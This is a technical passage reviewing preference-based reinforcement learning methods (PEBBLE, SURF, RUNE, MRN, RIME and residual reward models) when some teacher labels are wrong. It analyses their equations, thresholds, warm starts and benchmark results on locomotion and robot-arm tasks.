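
The size of the value error also doesn't determine how badly the agent behaves. Suppose the reward model adds 0.05 to the true reward at every step. All values are then too high by exactly 5, which is the worst case the theorem allows, but the ranking of actions stays the same, so the agent behaves just as well. Conversely, overvaluing a state that the policy rarely visits barely changes δ, which is an average over visited states, but the agent may discover that state later and start to seek it out.

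The theorem also takes δ as given and doesn't derive it from an error rate such as 10% or 20%, so it can't predict the scores in the table above. It shows how a reward error can accumulate over time, but the evidence that wrong labels cause large losses comes from the experiments.

### Methods designed to need fewer labels

Several algorithms extend PEBBLE to learn from fewer labels. Cheng and colleagues compared three of them, SURF, RUNE and MRN, with PEBBLE under the Mistake teacher. The table gives averages over five error rates from 10% to 30%, with ten runs at each. Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped scores are returns, and the rest are success rates in percent.

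| Algorithm | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50 | 19 | 26 |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| MRN | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 43 | 16 | 11 |

PEBBLE had the highest average of the four on every task, although RIME, the method Cheng and colleagues propose, beat it on all but Cheetah. The differences on Sweep Into are too small to mean much, since standard deviations there range from 19 to 30 points. The averages also can't be compared with PEBBLE's fixed-budget scores, because every algorithm received at least twice as many labels once the error rate reached 20%. Some of the other three matched or beat PEBBLE at low error rates but fell behind as the rate rose. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing label efficiency makes an algorithm depend too much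 on label quality.

The evidence is clearest for MRN, because Cheng and colleagues also ran it with an error-free teacher. With that teacher, MRN succeeded on Hammer 67% of the time, while PEBBLE succeeded 37% of the time. With the Mistake teacher, MRN averaged 6% and PEBBLE 26%. The error-free results for SURF and RUNE come from other studies with different budgets.

**SURF** (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two steps to PEBBLE's reward learning to get more training data out of each label. The first takes a random stretch of each clip in a labelled pair and keeps the original label, assuming that a teacher would judge the shorter clips the same way. The second draws unlabelled pairs from the agent's past experience and labels them with the reward model. SURF uses these pseudo-labels only when the model's predicted probability that one clip is preferred exceeds 0.99 or 0.999, depending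 on the task. With an error-free teacher, SURF matched SAC on a window-opening task with 400 labels, while PEBBLE needed 2,500.

Both steps can turn one wrong label into many. In the version Cheng and colleagues ran, clips are 60 steps long before cutting and 45 to 55 steps after. A single pair has 1,441 possible cuts, which overlap heavily and all carry the same label. If that label is wrong, the network trains on the same error in many slightly different pairs and is more likely to learn it as a general pattern.

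The confidence threshold, which Park and colleagues included because inaccurate pseudo-labels can harm learning, gives limited protection. If a teacher reverses 10% of its labels, a model that accurately estimated the probability of each answer would never be more than 90% sure of one, so no pseudo-label would pass. Any pseudo-label that does pass therefore comes from an overconfident model. Many of these pseudo-labels may still be right, but a model that has memorised a reversed label can confidently repeat the mistake on unlabelled pairs and then train on the result.

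**RUNE** changes how the agent explores. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, pay the agent a bonus for visiting states on which PEBBLE's three reward models disagree:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

The first term is the average of the three predictions and the second is their standard deviation. The weight β_t, which is unrelated to the teacher's rationality constant, shrinks over time at the rate ρ. Liang and colleagues reason that the models' predictions differ where the teacher has given few answers, so the bonus leads the agent to behaviour worth asking the teacher about. With an error-free teacher and 10,000 labels, RUNE solved Sweep Into in every run, while PEBBLE averaged 80%.

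Wrong labels make disagreement among the three models a less reliable sign that a region is new. The models train on the same labels in different random batches, so contradictory labels can make them disagree even where the teacher has answered many questions. The bonus then draws the agent to regions with contradictory labels instead of new ones. If all three models memorise the same wrong label, they agree, and the bonus does not draw the agent back.

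This probably doesn't explain all of RUNE's losses, because the bonus was small and brief in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues set β₀ to 0.05, so the bonus was about 0.05 at most, while predicted rewards ranged from −1 to 1. If t counts the agent's steps, the bonus's weight halved every 700 steps on Walker and every 7,000 steps on Button Press. Yet RUNE trailed PEBBLE by 23 points on Button Press, its largest deficit on the robot-arm tasks. Early exploration may have changed which clips the teacher saw, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

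**MRN** uses every label twice. Its reward model trains on the labels with the usual loss, and Liu and colleagues add an outer loop that also tests the critic on them. The critic predicts a preference from the values it assigns to the first step of each clip:

$$P_\theta[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_1, a^0_1)}{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_1, a^0_1) + \exp Q_\theta(s^1_1, a^1_1)}$$

Every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, MRN copies the critic and updates the copy once with the current rewards. It then compares the copy's predictions with the teacher's labels and adjusts the reward model so that the same update would have brought the predictions closer to the labels. This helps when labels are correct but scarce. With 100 labels on Walker, MRN did clearly better than PEBBLE, and the advantage shrank as Liu and colleagues raised the number of labels to 2,000.

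A reversed label affects MRN's reward model in two ways. The usual loss pushes the reward model to score the worse clip higher, and the outer loop pushes it towards rewards that make the critic do the same. In PEBBLE, a wrong label reaches the critic only through the reward model's predictions, so a label that the model has not fitted does little harm. MRN lacks this protection because its outer loop adjusts the rewards whenever the critic's ranking of two clips contradicts their label. Liu and colleagues tested MRN only with correct labels, and they list its reliance on feedback quality as a limitation.

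## Filtering and flipping suspect labels with a denoising discriminator

PEBBLE trains on every label it receives, so its reward model can memorise the wrong ones. RIME, by Cheng and colleagues, filters the labels with a denoising discriminator. In each feedback session, the discriminator compares all the labels collected so far with the reward model's predictions. It keeps labels that fit reasonably well, drops those that fit badly and reverses those that fit extremely badly. RIME also begins preference learning with a pretrained reward model, which is called a warm start, but is otherwise the same as PEBBLE.

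### The small-loss rule

The filter relies on the small-loss rule, which assumes that labels the current model fits well are more likely to be correct. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces the rule to Arpit and colleagues' finding that deep networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Early in training, wrong labels therefore tend to have larger losses than correct ones, and a training program can use this difference to exclude them.

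PbRL is a difficult setting for this rule. A Walker run with 500 labels collects them 50 at a time, so after the first session the model has learned its simple patterns from only 50 comparisons. The data also change as the agent improves. When a robot first manages to stand, correct labels about standing may contradict what the model learned from clips of crawling and so have large losses, as wrong labels do. Disagreement sampling adds to the problem by favouring uncertain pairs.

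The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the rule works poorly when the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap heavily. On close pairs, these losses are bound to overlap. If the model rightly gives the better clip a probability of 55%, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong label has a loss of 0.80. A threshold strict enough to remove the wrong label would also remove correct labels from other pairs on which the model is slightly mistaken.

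*Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) adds that wrong labels can still pass the selection, that discarded examples may hold useful information, and that the discarding schedule usually has to suit the task. RIME recovers some of the discarded information by flipping labels and computes much of its threshold from the current losses, but it has no separate remedy for wrong labels that pass the selection.

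### How badly a reversed label must fit

Cheng and colleagues base their threshold on a theorem about reversed labels. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a definite preference, it is the same as the cross-entropy loss:

$$D = -\ln p$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the teacher's answer. The theorem assumes that correct labels have a loss of at most ρ, and the bound follows in three steps.

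1. If $-\ln p_{\text{true}} \le \rho$, the correct answer has a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$.
2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the reversed answer has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$.
3. A reversed label therefore has a divergence of at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \mathcal{O}(\rho^2)$$

For example, if ρ is 0.5, every correct answer has a probability of at least 0.61 and its reverse has at most 0.39, so a reversed label has a divergence of at least 0.93. The approximation on the right gives 0.94.

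In this example, any threshold between 0.5 and 0.93 separates correct labels from reversed ones perfectly. Such a threshold is guaranteed to exist only when ρ is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the loss of a coin flip. At ρ = 1, correct labels can have losses of up to 1 and reversed labels can have losses as low as 0.46, so the ranges overlap. When ρ is below 0.69, the model already favours the better clip in every pair, so the theorem guarantees a perfect filter only when the filter is no longer needed. For any other model, the theorem suggests where to put the threshold, but how well it works has to be tested experimentally.

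The assumption must also hold for pairs with reversed labels, but it fails when the network memorises those labels. If the network gives a reversed label a probability of 0.95, the label's divergence is only 0.05, so the filter keeps it.

Cheng and colleagues also apply the bound to pairs that are truly tied, where the wrong label is a definite preference. This part of their proof is wrong because it looks for a function's maximum at the ends of its range, when the peak lies in between. At ρ = 1, the model may give one clip of a tied pair a probability of 0.84. A label marking that clip as preferred then has a divergence of 0.18, well below the supposed minimum of 0.46. The error hardly affects the main experiments, since exact ties almost never occur with the Mistake teacher.

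### The threshold for keeping a label

RIME keeps a label if its divergence is below

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t \cdot s_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms are the theorem's approximation, with α set to 0.5. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME can't measure ρ as the theorem defines it. Instead, it uses the largest divergence among the labels it trained on in the previous update. Before the first session, ρ is infinite and so is the threshold, so RIME initially drops no labels.

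A smaller ρ gives a higher, more lenient threshold, because reversed labels must stand out if the model fits all correct labels closely. At ρ = 0.1, the first two terms add up to 2.35, and a label passes if the model gives it a probability above about 10%. At ρ = 1, they add up to 0.5, and the probability must be above about 61%. Their sum is lowest at ρ = 2, where it is 0.31, so RIME never drops a label to which the model gives a probability of 74% or more.

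The third term makes the filter more tolerant when the data are changing. The quantity $s_{\text{KL}}$ is the standard deviation of the divergences. Cheng and colleagues expect unfamiliar behaviour to make the losses fluctuate, which raises $s_{\text{KL}}$ and spares correct labels that the model can't yet predict. The weight β_t shrinks as training goes on:

$$\beta_t = \max(1,\; 3 - kt)$$

Here t counts the reward model's passes over the data, and k is 1/30 for locomotion and 1/300 for the robot arm. The weight therefore falls from 3 to 1 over 60 passes for locomotion and 600 for the robot arm. On Walker, 60 passes are 30% to 40% of the reward model's training.

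Cheng and colleagues compared $s_{\text{KL}}$ with three alternatives on Walker with 30% of labels reversed: disagreement among the three reward models, both measures together, and no third term. $s_{\text{KL}}$ alone did best over ten runs. Disagreement fluctuated sharply at every feedback session, and they suggest that this often made the filter too loose for new labels.

### The threshold for reversing a label

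RIME reverses a label if its divergence exceeds 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which means the model gives the teacher's answer a probability below 1 in 1,000. This requires the model's total predicted reward for the other clip to be at least 6.9 higher, an average of 0.14 per step for a 50-step clip. Predicted rewards range from −1 to 1, so a model can reach this confidence without extreme predictions.

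A reversed label has little direct effect on training. The model already gives the new answer a probability above 0.999, so the label's gradient on the predicted reward gap is below 0.001 in size. Removing the original label matters far more, because its gradient was above 0.999, but dropping the label without reversing it would also have removed that gradient. The reversed label probably helps keep the prediction stable, since its gradient grows if other labels start to move the prediction the wrong way. Cheng and colleagues argue that reversing labels makes fuller use of the data and makes the model more confident, and RIME scored lower without this step in all four settings where they removed it.

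### One session, step by step

Suppose that the last update left ρ at 0.5, and that $s_{\text{KL}}$ is 0.3 and β_t is 2. The threshold is then 0.94 + 0.60 = 1.54, which corresponds to a probability of 0.21. The teacher's new labels might include these five:

| Model's probability for the teacher's answer | Divergence | RIME's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | Keep |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | Keep |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | Keep |
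| 0.10 | 2.30 | Drop |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | Reverse |

The third label passes only because β_t is still high. At β_t = 1 the threshold would be 1.24, and RIME would drop it.

RIME then trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels, relabels the replay buffer as PEBBLE does, and sets ρ to the largest remaining divergence. Dropped labels stay in storage, and RIME checks the whole collection again at the next session, so a dropped label can return if the model's predictions have changed.

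*Preference VLM* (2025), which combines labels from a vision-language model with labels from people, uses a similar pair of thresholds. It sends a random sample of the pairs in the middle group to a person, as many as the annotation budget allows, instead of dropping that group's labels.

RIME's procedure is circular because ρ is supposed to describe correct labels, but RIME measures it on labels that passed its own filter. Suppose the third label in the table is wrong. If training raises its probability only to 0.35, it may become the worst-fitted label in the set. Then ρ is 1.05 and, with the other settings unchanged, the next threshold drops to 1.08, which makes the filter stricter for every label, including correct ones. If the network memorises the wrong label instead, the largest remaining divergence might be 0.2. The threshold then rises to 2.31 and RIME accepts the fourth label, which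 it had just dropped, so one memorised error can lead RIME to accept others.

In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the threshold instead settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. RIME therefore kept a label only if its reward model assigned it a probability of at least 38% on Walker or 49% on Button Press. On Button Press, these were roughly the labels that agreed with the reward model. This protects a good reward model but makes a bad one harder to correct, since RIME drops many of the labels that contradict it.

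### Results against PEBBLE

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME alongside PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN with the Mistake teacher, using the same label budgets. The scores are again averages over five error rates, with ten runs at each. The first three are returns, and the rest are success rates in percent.

| Task | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 838 ± 133 | 692 ± 193 |
| Cheetah | 602 ± 96 | 605 ± 127 |
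| Quadruped | 416 ± 181 | 209 ± 107 |
| Button Press | 86 ± 23 | 50 ± 30 |
| Sweep Into | 52 ± 43 | 19 ± 30 |
| Hammer | 42 ± 42 | 26 ± 32 |

RIME doubled PEBBLE's score on Quadruped and nearly tripled it on Sweep Into, but did no better on Cheetah. The standard deviations are large partly because they pool runs with low and high error rates. If the 50 runs behind each score are independent, RIME's lead is more than four times its standard error on Walker and about twice its standard error on Hammer, where the evidence is weakest.

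An independent test supports most of these results but not the one for Walker. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* includes five runs of both algorithms with uniform noise, using the label budgets that Cheng and colleagues set for 30% errors. At that error rate, RIME beat PEBBLE by 313 to 130 on Quadruped and again matched it on Cheetah (473 to 466). RIME was also far ahead on the robot-arm tasks, which this study scores by return. On Button Press, for example, it scored 2,782 to PEBBLE's 259.

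On Walker, however, RIME scored 363 and PEBBLE 535. RIME had scored 741 in the original experiments with the same number of labels and error rate. The runs vary too much to conclude that RIME is worse than PEBBLE on this task, but the drop from 741 to 363 is nearly four times its standard error. Both studies list nearly the same settings, so the cause is unclear. The new Walker scores were close at lower error rates, with 848 for RIME and 864 for PEBBLE at 10%, and 633 for RIME and 563 for PEBBLE at 20%.

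### Results with the other teachers

Cheng and colleagues also ran RIME with four of the other standard teachers, five times each. For comparison, the table gives PEBBLE's scores with the same teachers in brackets.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 959 (877) | 678 (620) | 100 (100) | 56 (37) |
| Equal | 955 (931) | 784 (743) | 100 (100) | 54 (53) |
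| Skip | 951 (904) | 756 (776) | 100 (100) | 55 (55) |
| Myopic | 952 (763) | 688 (623) | 100 (99.8) | 71 (48) |

The Oracle's row shows that filtering can't explain all of RIME's lead. This teacher makes no errors, so the discriminator can only drop or flip correct labels, yet RIME beat PEBBLE by 82 points on Walker. The gain probably comes from the warm start, which may also explain some of RIME's lead with the Mistake teacher.

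RIME's largest gain on Walker came with the Myopic teacher. Myopic errs systematically by favoring clips with good endings, but the reward model doesn't take a step's position in the clip as input, so it can't directly represent this preference. Myopic's wrong labels may therefore look like exceptions to the pattern in its many correct labels. That would make them easy to filter, though the experiment doesn't show which labels RIME dropped. On Quadruped and Hammer, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

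### Fixed thresholds and sensitivity to settings

A simpler filter would keep every label whose divergence is below a fixed threshold. Cheng and colleagues tried five thresholds with 30% of labels reversed, running each five times.

| Threshold | Lowest probability kept | Walker | Button Press (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 98 ± 92 | 37 ± 45 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 179 ± 165 | 65 ± 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 256 ± 88 | 58 ± 42 |
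| 1.1 | 0.33 | 468 ± 186 | 49 ± 38 |
| 1.3 | 0.27 | 325 ± 79 | 57 ± 34 |
| RIME's changing threshold | Varies | 741 ± 139 | 80 ± 28 |

Filtering with the wrong threshold can be worse than not filtering. Without filtering, PEBBLE scored 431 on Walker with the same number of labels, and four of the five fixed thresholds did worse. A strict threshold is probably most harmful at the start, when the model's predictions are poor, because it removes correct labels that could have improved them and keeps labels that match the early predictions. RIME's early leniency seems to matter more than the final value of its threshold, since that threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and a fixed threshold of 0.9 scored only 256. On Button Press, where labels are more plentiful, every fixed threshold beat PEBBLE's 22%.

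RIME's changing threshold still has settings to tune. Cheng and colleagues varied them on Walker with 1,000 labels and 30% errors. Of the four values of α they tried, from 0.3 to 0.6, the theorem's value of 0.5 worked best. Performance was sensitive to the weight of the third term, which they attribute to the small number of labels and the short training of the reward model. A starting weight of 3 and a decay rate of 1/30 worked best. They advise pairing a higher starting weight with faster decay, so that the weight reaches its minimum a third to half of the way through training.

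A stricter threshold for reversing labels, 4 ln 10 (a probability of 1 in 10,000), did better on Walker than the 3 ln 10 used in the main experiments. Cheng and colleagues kept 3 ln 10 because it gave balanced results across the locomotion tasks. They used the same α, starting weight and reversal threshold on all six tasks, so RIME doesn't need complete retuning for each one. But they could compare settings by the true return, which is unavailable when the reward exists only in a person's judgement. They list the extra tuning as a limitation.

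### Other ways to limit wrong labels

Fitting a reward model to preferences is a classification problem, so methods for training classifiers when some labels are wrong also apply. Cheng and colleagues added four of these methods to PEBBLE.

**Adaptive denoising training (ADT)** comes from research on recommender systems. Like RIME, it drops the labels with the largest losses, but it sets the share of labels to drop instead of a loss threshold. That share rises steadily from zero to 30%.

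**Mean absolute error (MAE)** replaces the cross-entropy loss with the distance between the label and the prediction, or 1 − p. In the earlier example, where the model gives the better clip a probability of 0.88, cross-entropy gives a correct label a pull of 0.12 and a reversed label a pull of 0.88. With MAE, the pull is p(1 − p), which is about 0.1 for both. MAE removes the extra influence of surprising labels, but it also weakens correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet.

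**t-CE** is a compromise between the two losses. The cross-entropy loss equals an infinite sum, and t-CE keeps only the first t terms:

$$-\ln p = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^i}{i} \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{(1-p)^i}{i}$$

With one term, the loss is MAE, and as terms are added it approaches cross-entropy. Cheng and colleagues used four terms, which lowers the reversed label's pull in the example from 0.88 to 0.35 and leaves the correct label's pull at 0.12.

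**Label smoothing** changes the labels themselves. It turns a preference of (1, 0) into (0.95, 0.05), so the model stops growing more confident once it reaches 95%. In the example, smoothing reduces the correct label's pull to 0.07 but the reversed label's only to 0.83. The reversed label then has twelve times the pull of the correct one, compared with seven times under plain cross-entropy.

The table shows the scores with 30% of labels reversed.

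| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press (%) | Hammer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22 ± 14 | 9 ± 5 |
| PEBBLE + ADT | 572 ± 247 | 295 ± 194 | 74 ± 21 | 38 ± 26 |
| PEBBLE + MAE | 453 ± 295 | 246 ± 22 | 71 ± 31 | 18 ± 27 |
| PEBBLE + t-CE | 548 ± 240 | 234 ± 47 | 36 ± 35 | 20 ± 31 |
| PEBBLE + label smoothing | 425 ± 172 | 117 ± 32 | 28 ± 21 | 4 ± 2 |
| RIME | 741 ± 139 | 301 ± 184 | 80 ± 28 | 58.5 ± 42 |

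PEBBLE's Quadruped score in the table appears to come from a run with 2,000 labels, while RIME's comes from runs with 4,000. PEBBLE scored 165 with 4,000 labels, so RIME's advantage on Quadruped is smaller than the table shows.

Label smoothing made almost no difference, which fits its effect on the pulls. Lee and colleagues had already tested the same formula in B-Pref, on Walker with 500 labels and the Mistake teacher, and found only marginal gains over five runs. They say the technique follows Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 adjustment softens the model's prediction instead of the label. When the model gives a label a probability near zero, softening the prediction reduces the label's pull to almost nothing, while softening the label leaves the pull at about 0.95. The poor results for label smoothing therefore don't show that the 2017 adjustment fails.

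ADT came closest to RIME, matching it on Quadruped and trailing by six points on Button Press. RIME had large leads on Walker and Hammer, but neither is more than 1.4 times its standard error if each score comes from five runs, as RIME's appear to. Each method also had an advantage in this comparison. ADT stops at dropping 30% of the labels, which is exactly the test's error rate, a number users would rarely know in advance. RIME had its warm start, and without it scored below ADT on Walker and Button Press. These results support dropping suspect labels more strongly than they support RIME's threshold.

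RIME's average success rate of 58.5% on Hammer is also a poor guide to what a single run will achieve. The standard deviation is 42, close to the maximum possible with this average, about 49, which would require every run to score either 0 or 100. Most runs must therefore have ended near one extreme or the other, even with 80,000 labels each. PEBBLE's runs varied far less because nearly all of them failed.

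## Warm-starting the reward model

An agent trained with PEBBLE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, gets worse for a while when preference learning begins. During exploration, the policy and the critic train together on the novelty reward. PEBBLE then keeps the policy and the stored experience, but starts the critic and the reward model from random weights. Cheng and colleagues found that performance drops sharply at this point, and they call the drop the transition gap. It is clearly visible when some labels are wrong.

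PEBBLE's choice to discard the old critic makes some sense, because that critic estimates future novelty and not what the teacher wants. But the new critic's values are arbitrary at first, and the actor follows them. The critic then learns from a reward model fitted to a single feedback session. On Walker with 30% errors, that session has 100 labels, about 30 of them reversed. By the time the critic's values are useful, the policy may have lost much of what it gained from exploration.

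Performance can also drop without preference labels. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a policy that had already reached medium performance got worse when it continued training with a randomly initialised critic, because the untrained critic gave it a poor learning signal. Part of PEBBLE's drop would therefore probably occur even with a perfect teacher, and wrong labels make recovery harder.

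Some newer methods still train no reward model during initial exploration. One example is *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which learns rewards from a vision-language model's judgements.

### How RIME carries everything over

RIME trains the reward model during exploration too, using the novelty reward as its target. The reward model's output lies between −1 and 1, so RIME first rescales the novelty reward to that range:

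$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t) = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}}(s_t) - \bar r}{3\sigma_r},\; -1+\delta,\; 1-\delta\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the novelty rewards, and δ is a tiny constant (10⁻⁸). A state of average novelty gets 0, a state one standard deviation above average gets 0.33, and anything three or more standard deviations above gets almost 1. The reward model then learns to predict these values by minimising the squared error:

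$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat r_\psi(s_t,a_t) - r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t)\big)^2\right]$$

A state's target falls as the agent visits its surroundings more often.

Exploration lasts 9,000 steps on most tasks. RIME then keeps the policy, the critic and the reward model. These are consistent with each other because the reward model predicts novelty, the critic predicts future novelty and the policy is trained to maximize it. When the first labels change the reward, the critic only has to adjust its values instead of learning them from scratch. Cheng and colleagues compared training with and without the warm start on Walker and Quadruped with 30% of labels reversed, and the warm start led to a smaller drop in performance and a faster recovery.

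The reward model has to switch from squared error to cross-entropy loss when the labels arrive, and *Residual Reward Models* describes a case where such a switch failed. A reward model pretrained on 50 demonstrations of Button Press switched to preference labels after 400,000 steps. Its gradients immediately fell to almost zero, so it stopped learning, and the agent's success rate levelled off at 20%. The paper attributes this to differences in the scale and direction of the two losses' gradients. RIME's scores show no sign of a similar failure. Its pretraining is much shorter, and most of its targets are far from −1 and 1, near which a tanh output barely responds to new labels. Either difference could explain the better result, but neither paper tests this.

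### What the label filter gains

A reward model with random weights ranks clips arbitrarily, so at first a label's loss doesn't indicate whether the label is correct. Early filtering errors can also lead to later ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that a warm-started model contains more information than a random one and so makes the filter more accurate at the start.

The benefit must come from the second session onwards, when the filter relies on a model that has learned from both the novelty reward and the first labels. In the first session, the threshold for keeping a label is still infinite, so the filter drops no labels.

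The warm start may even do some harm in the first session. The threshold for reversing a label is already active, and for 50-step clips a gap of 0.14 per step triggers it, which is less than half a standard deviation of novelty. RIME may therefore treat a label as almost certainly wrong when the teacher correctly prefers the less novel clip. In the published algorithm, such a label also passes the infinite threshold, so it enters the training set both as given and reversed, and the two copies together have the effect of a tie.

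### What each component contributes

Cheng and colleagues removed RIME's components in turn and ran each combination five times. Walker scores are returns, and Button Press scores are success rates in percent.

| Warm start | Threshold for keeping | Threshold for reversing | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button Press, 10% errors | Button Press, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
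| No | No | No | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93 ± 11 | 22 ± 14 |
| Yes | No | No | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 93 ± 12 | 26 ± 16 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97 ± 5 | 65 ± 27 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 886 ± 70 | 492 ± 188 | 90 ± 12 | 35 ± 24 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 842 ± 107 | 693 ± 167 | 97 ± 4 | 51 ± 30 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80 ± 28 |

The warm start does little by itself. It added 72 and 52 points on Walker and almost nothing on Button Press, and none of these differences is larger than about one standard error. These results suggest that closing the transition gap only slightly affects the final score unless the method also handles the wrong labels, although Cheng and colleagues call the gap "fatal to robustness".

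The warm start helps much more when combined with the filter, at least on Walker. At 30% errors, the warm start alone added 52 points and the two thresholds alone added 26, but together they added 310. Removing the warm start from the full method lowered the score by 284 points, 2.7 times the standard error. At 10% errors, the thresholds without a warm start scored below plain PEBBLE, although that difference could be due to chance.

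On Button Press, most of the improvement came from the thresholds. With 30% errors, they raised the success rate from 22% to 65%, and the warm start raised it to 80%, a difference of less than one standard error. The number of feedback sessions probably explains the contrast with Walker. At this error rate, a Walker run has ten sessions of 100 labels, while a Button Press run has 200 such sessions. A poor start therefore affects a much larger share of the Walker run, and the filter has less time to recover. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that the warm start matters most when labels are scarce.

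The ablation tests the warm start as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the pretrained reward model or the retained critic matters more.

### Why a reward for novelty might help

The teacher's preferences aren't based on novelty, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain why novelty should be a good first guess at them. The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents pretrained on novelty rewards can adapt quickly to a later task. That supports pretraining the agent, but not using novelty as the initial reward model.

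In locomotion, the novelty reward is plausibly related to the task. An untrained robot spends most of its time on the ground, so upright or fast-moving states are rare and earn a high novelty reward, although wild tumbling does too. The connection is weaker for a robot arm, which can reach unfamiliar states as easily by moving away from the button as by moving towards it. Cheng and colleagues shortened RIME's exploration on Cheetah to 2,000 steps without giving a reason, and Cheetah is the only one of the six tasks on which RIME didn't beat PEBBLE.

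A starting reward may also help without predicting the task. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) examined the predictions of randomly initialised reward models in small grid worlds, where an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. The predictions had peaks in places that changed with the random seed, and agents did much better when a peak happened to lie near the goal. Verma and Kambhampati removed the peaks by training the reward model to output the same constant, such as 0.4, for every state visited during exploration. In three runs on a 7 × 7 grid, this gave higher and more consistent returns than standard ways of initialising a network. Setting all the network's weights to zero also made the rewards uniform, but the agent then performed poorly.

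Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to simulated robots. They collected 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labelled every step with the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward model on these labels with a squared-error loss. The agent then trained briefly on the same data, so that the teacher's first questions would concern new behaviour. They added this warm start to PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and MRN on nine tasks. It significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. On Walker with 100 labels, PEBBLE's return rose from 174 to 490, and on Hammer with 7,500 labels its success rate rose from 10% to 66%.

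Muslimani and Taylor found that pretraining on randomly generated states worked significantly worse than pretraining on states from the simulator. The method failed when they gave the lowest reward to the behaviour of a fully trained agent, so the constant reward has to be roughly right for the states it covers, as zero is for random behaviour.

These results suggest that RIME's reward model might benefit from any sensible starting point, not only a novelty reward. But a constant reward gives two clips of familiar behaviour the same total, so a filter can't use it to check the label for that pair. Running RIME with a constant starting reward would show how much the novelty reward contributes. The simulated teachers in both studies made no errors, so it's also unclear whether a constant start helps when labels are wrong.

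### Adding a correction to a prior reward

A designer who knows something about the task can start from a more informative reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) derives one from demonstrations. With a single demonstration, the algorithm learned as much from 10 comparisons as it did from 20 to 35 without one, depending on the task. Adding lower-quality demonstrations could slow learning because they moved the starting reward further from the true one.

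*Residual Reward Models* keeps the prior reward fixed and trains a network to correct it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r^0$ is the prior and $r'_\psi$ is the learned correction, which also takes the prior's value as an input. The formula follows from assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around the prior. The most probable reward then minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the squared correction. In practice, the method replaces the penalty with a tanh function that keeps the correction between −1 and 1. Only the correction is trained on preferences, so the reward model never switches between losses. On Button Press, using the demonstration reward as a fixed prior led to 100% success, whereas fine-tuning it had stalled at 20%.

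The experiments use three kinds of prior. A "proxy" is a simple formula, such as the negative sum of the distances from the hand to the object and from the object to the goal. A language prior is code written by GPT-5, and an imitation prior comes from demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent on Button Press. Runs with the Stoc teacher build on PEBBLE, and runs with the Mistake teacher build on MRN.

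| Reward model | Stoc | Mistake, 10% | Mistake, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 72 | 16 | 2 |
| Proxy prior | 99 | 99 | 46 |
| Language prior | 95 | 91 | 49 |
| Imitation prior | 87 | 47 | 29 |

With 10% of labels reversed, the proxy prior raised the success rate from 16% to 99%. This is a much larger gain than RIME's warm start produced, but the prior contains task information that RIME doesn't have. The prior's designer has to know where the object and the goal are, and that the hand should move towards the object.

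The method still depends on accurate labels. Raising the label error rate from 10% to 15% halved the success rate with the proxy prior, a difference of about five wrong labels if these runs used only 100. The bound on the correction offers little protection because most of the priors have a range similar to the correction's, so wrong labels can outweigh them. In a separate test on Button Press and Door Unlock, agents trained on the priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, so a prior is often not enough without proper correction.

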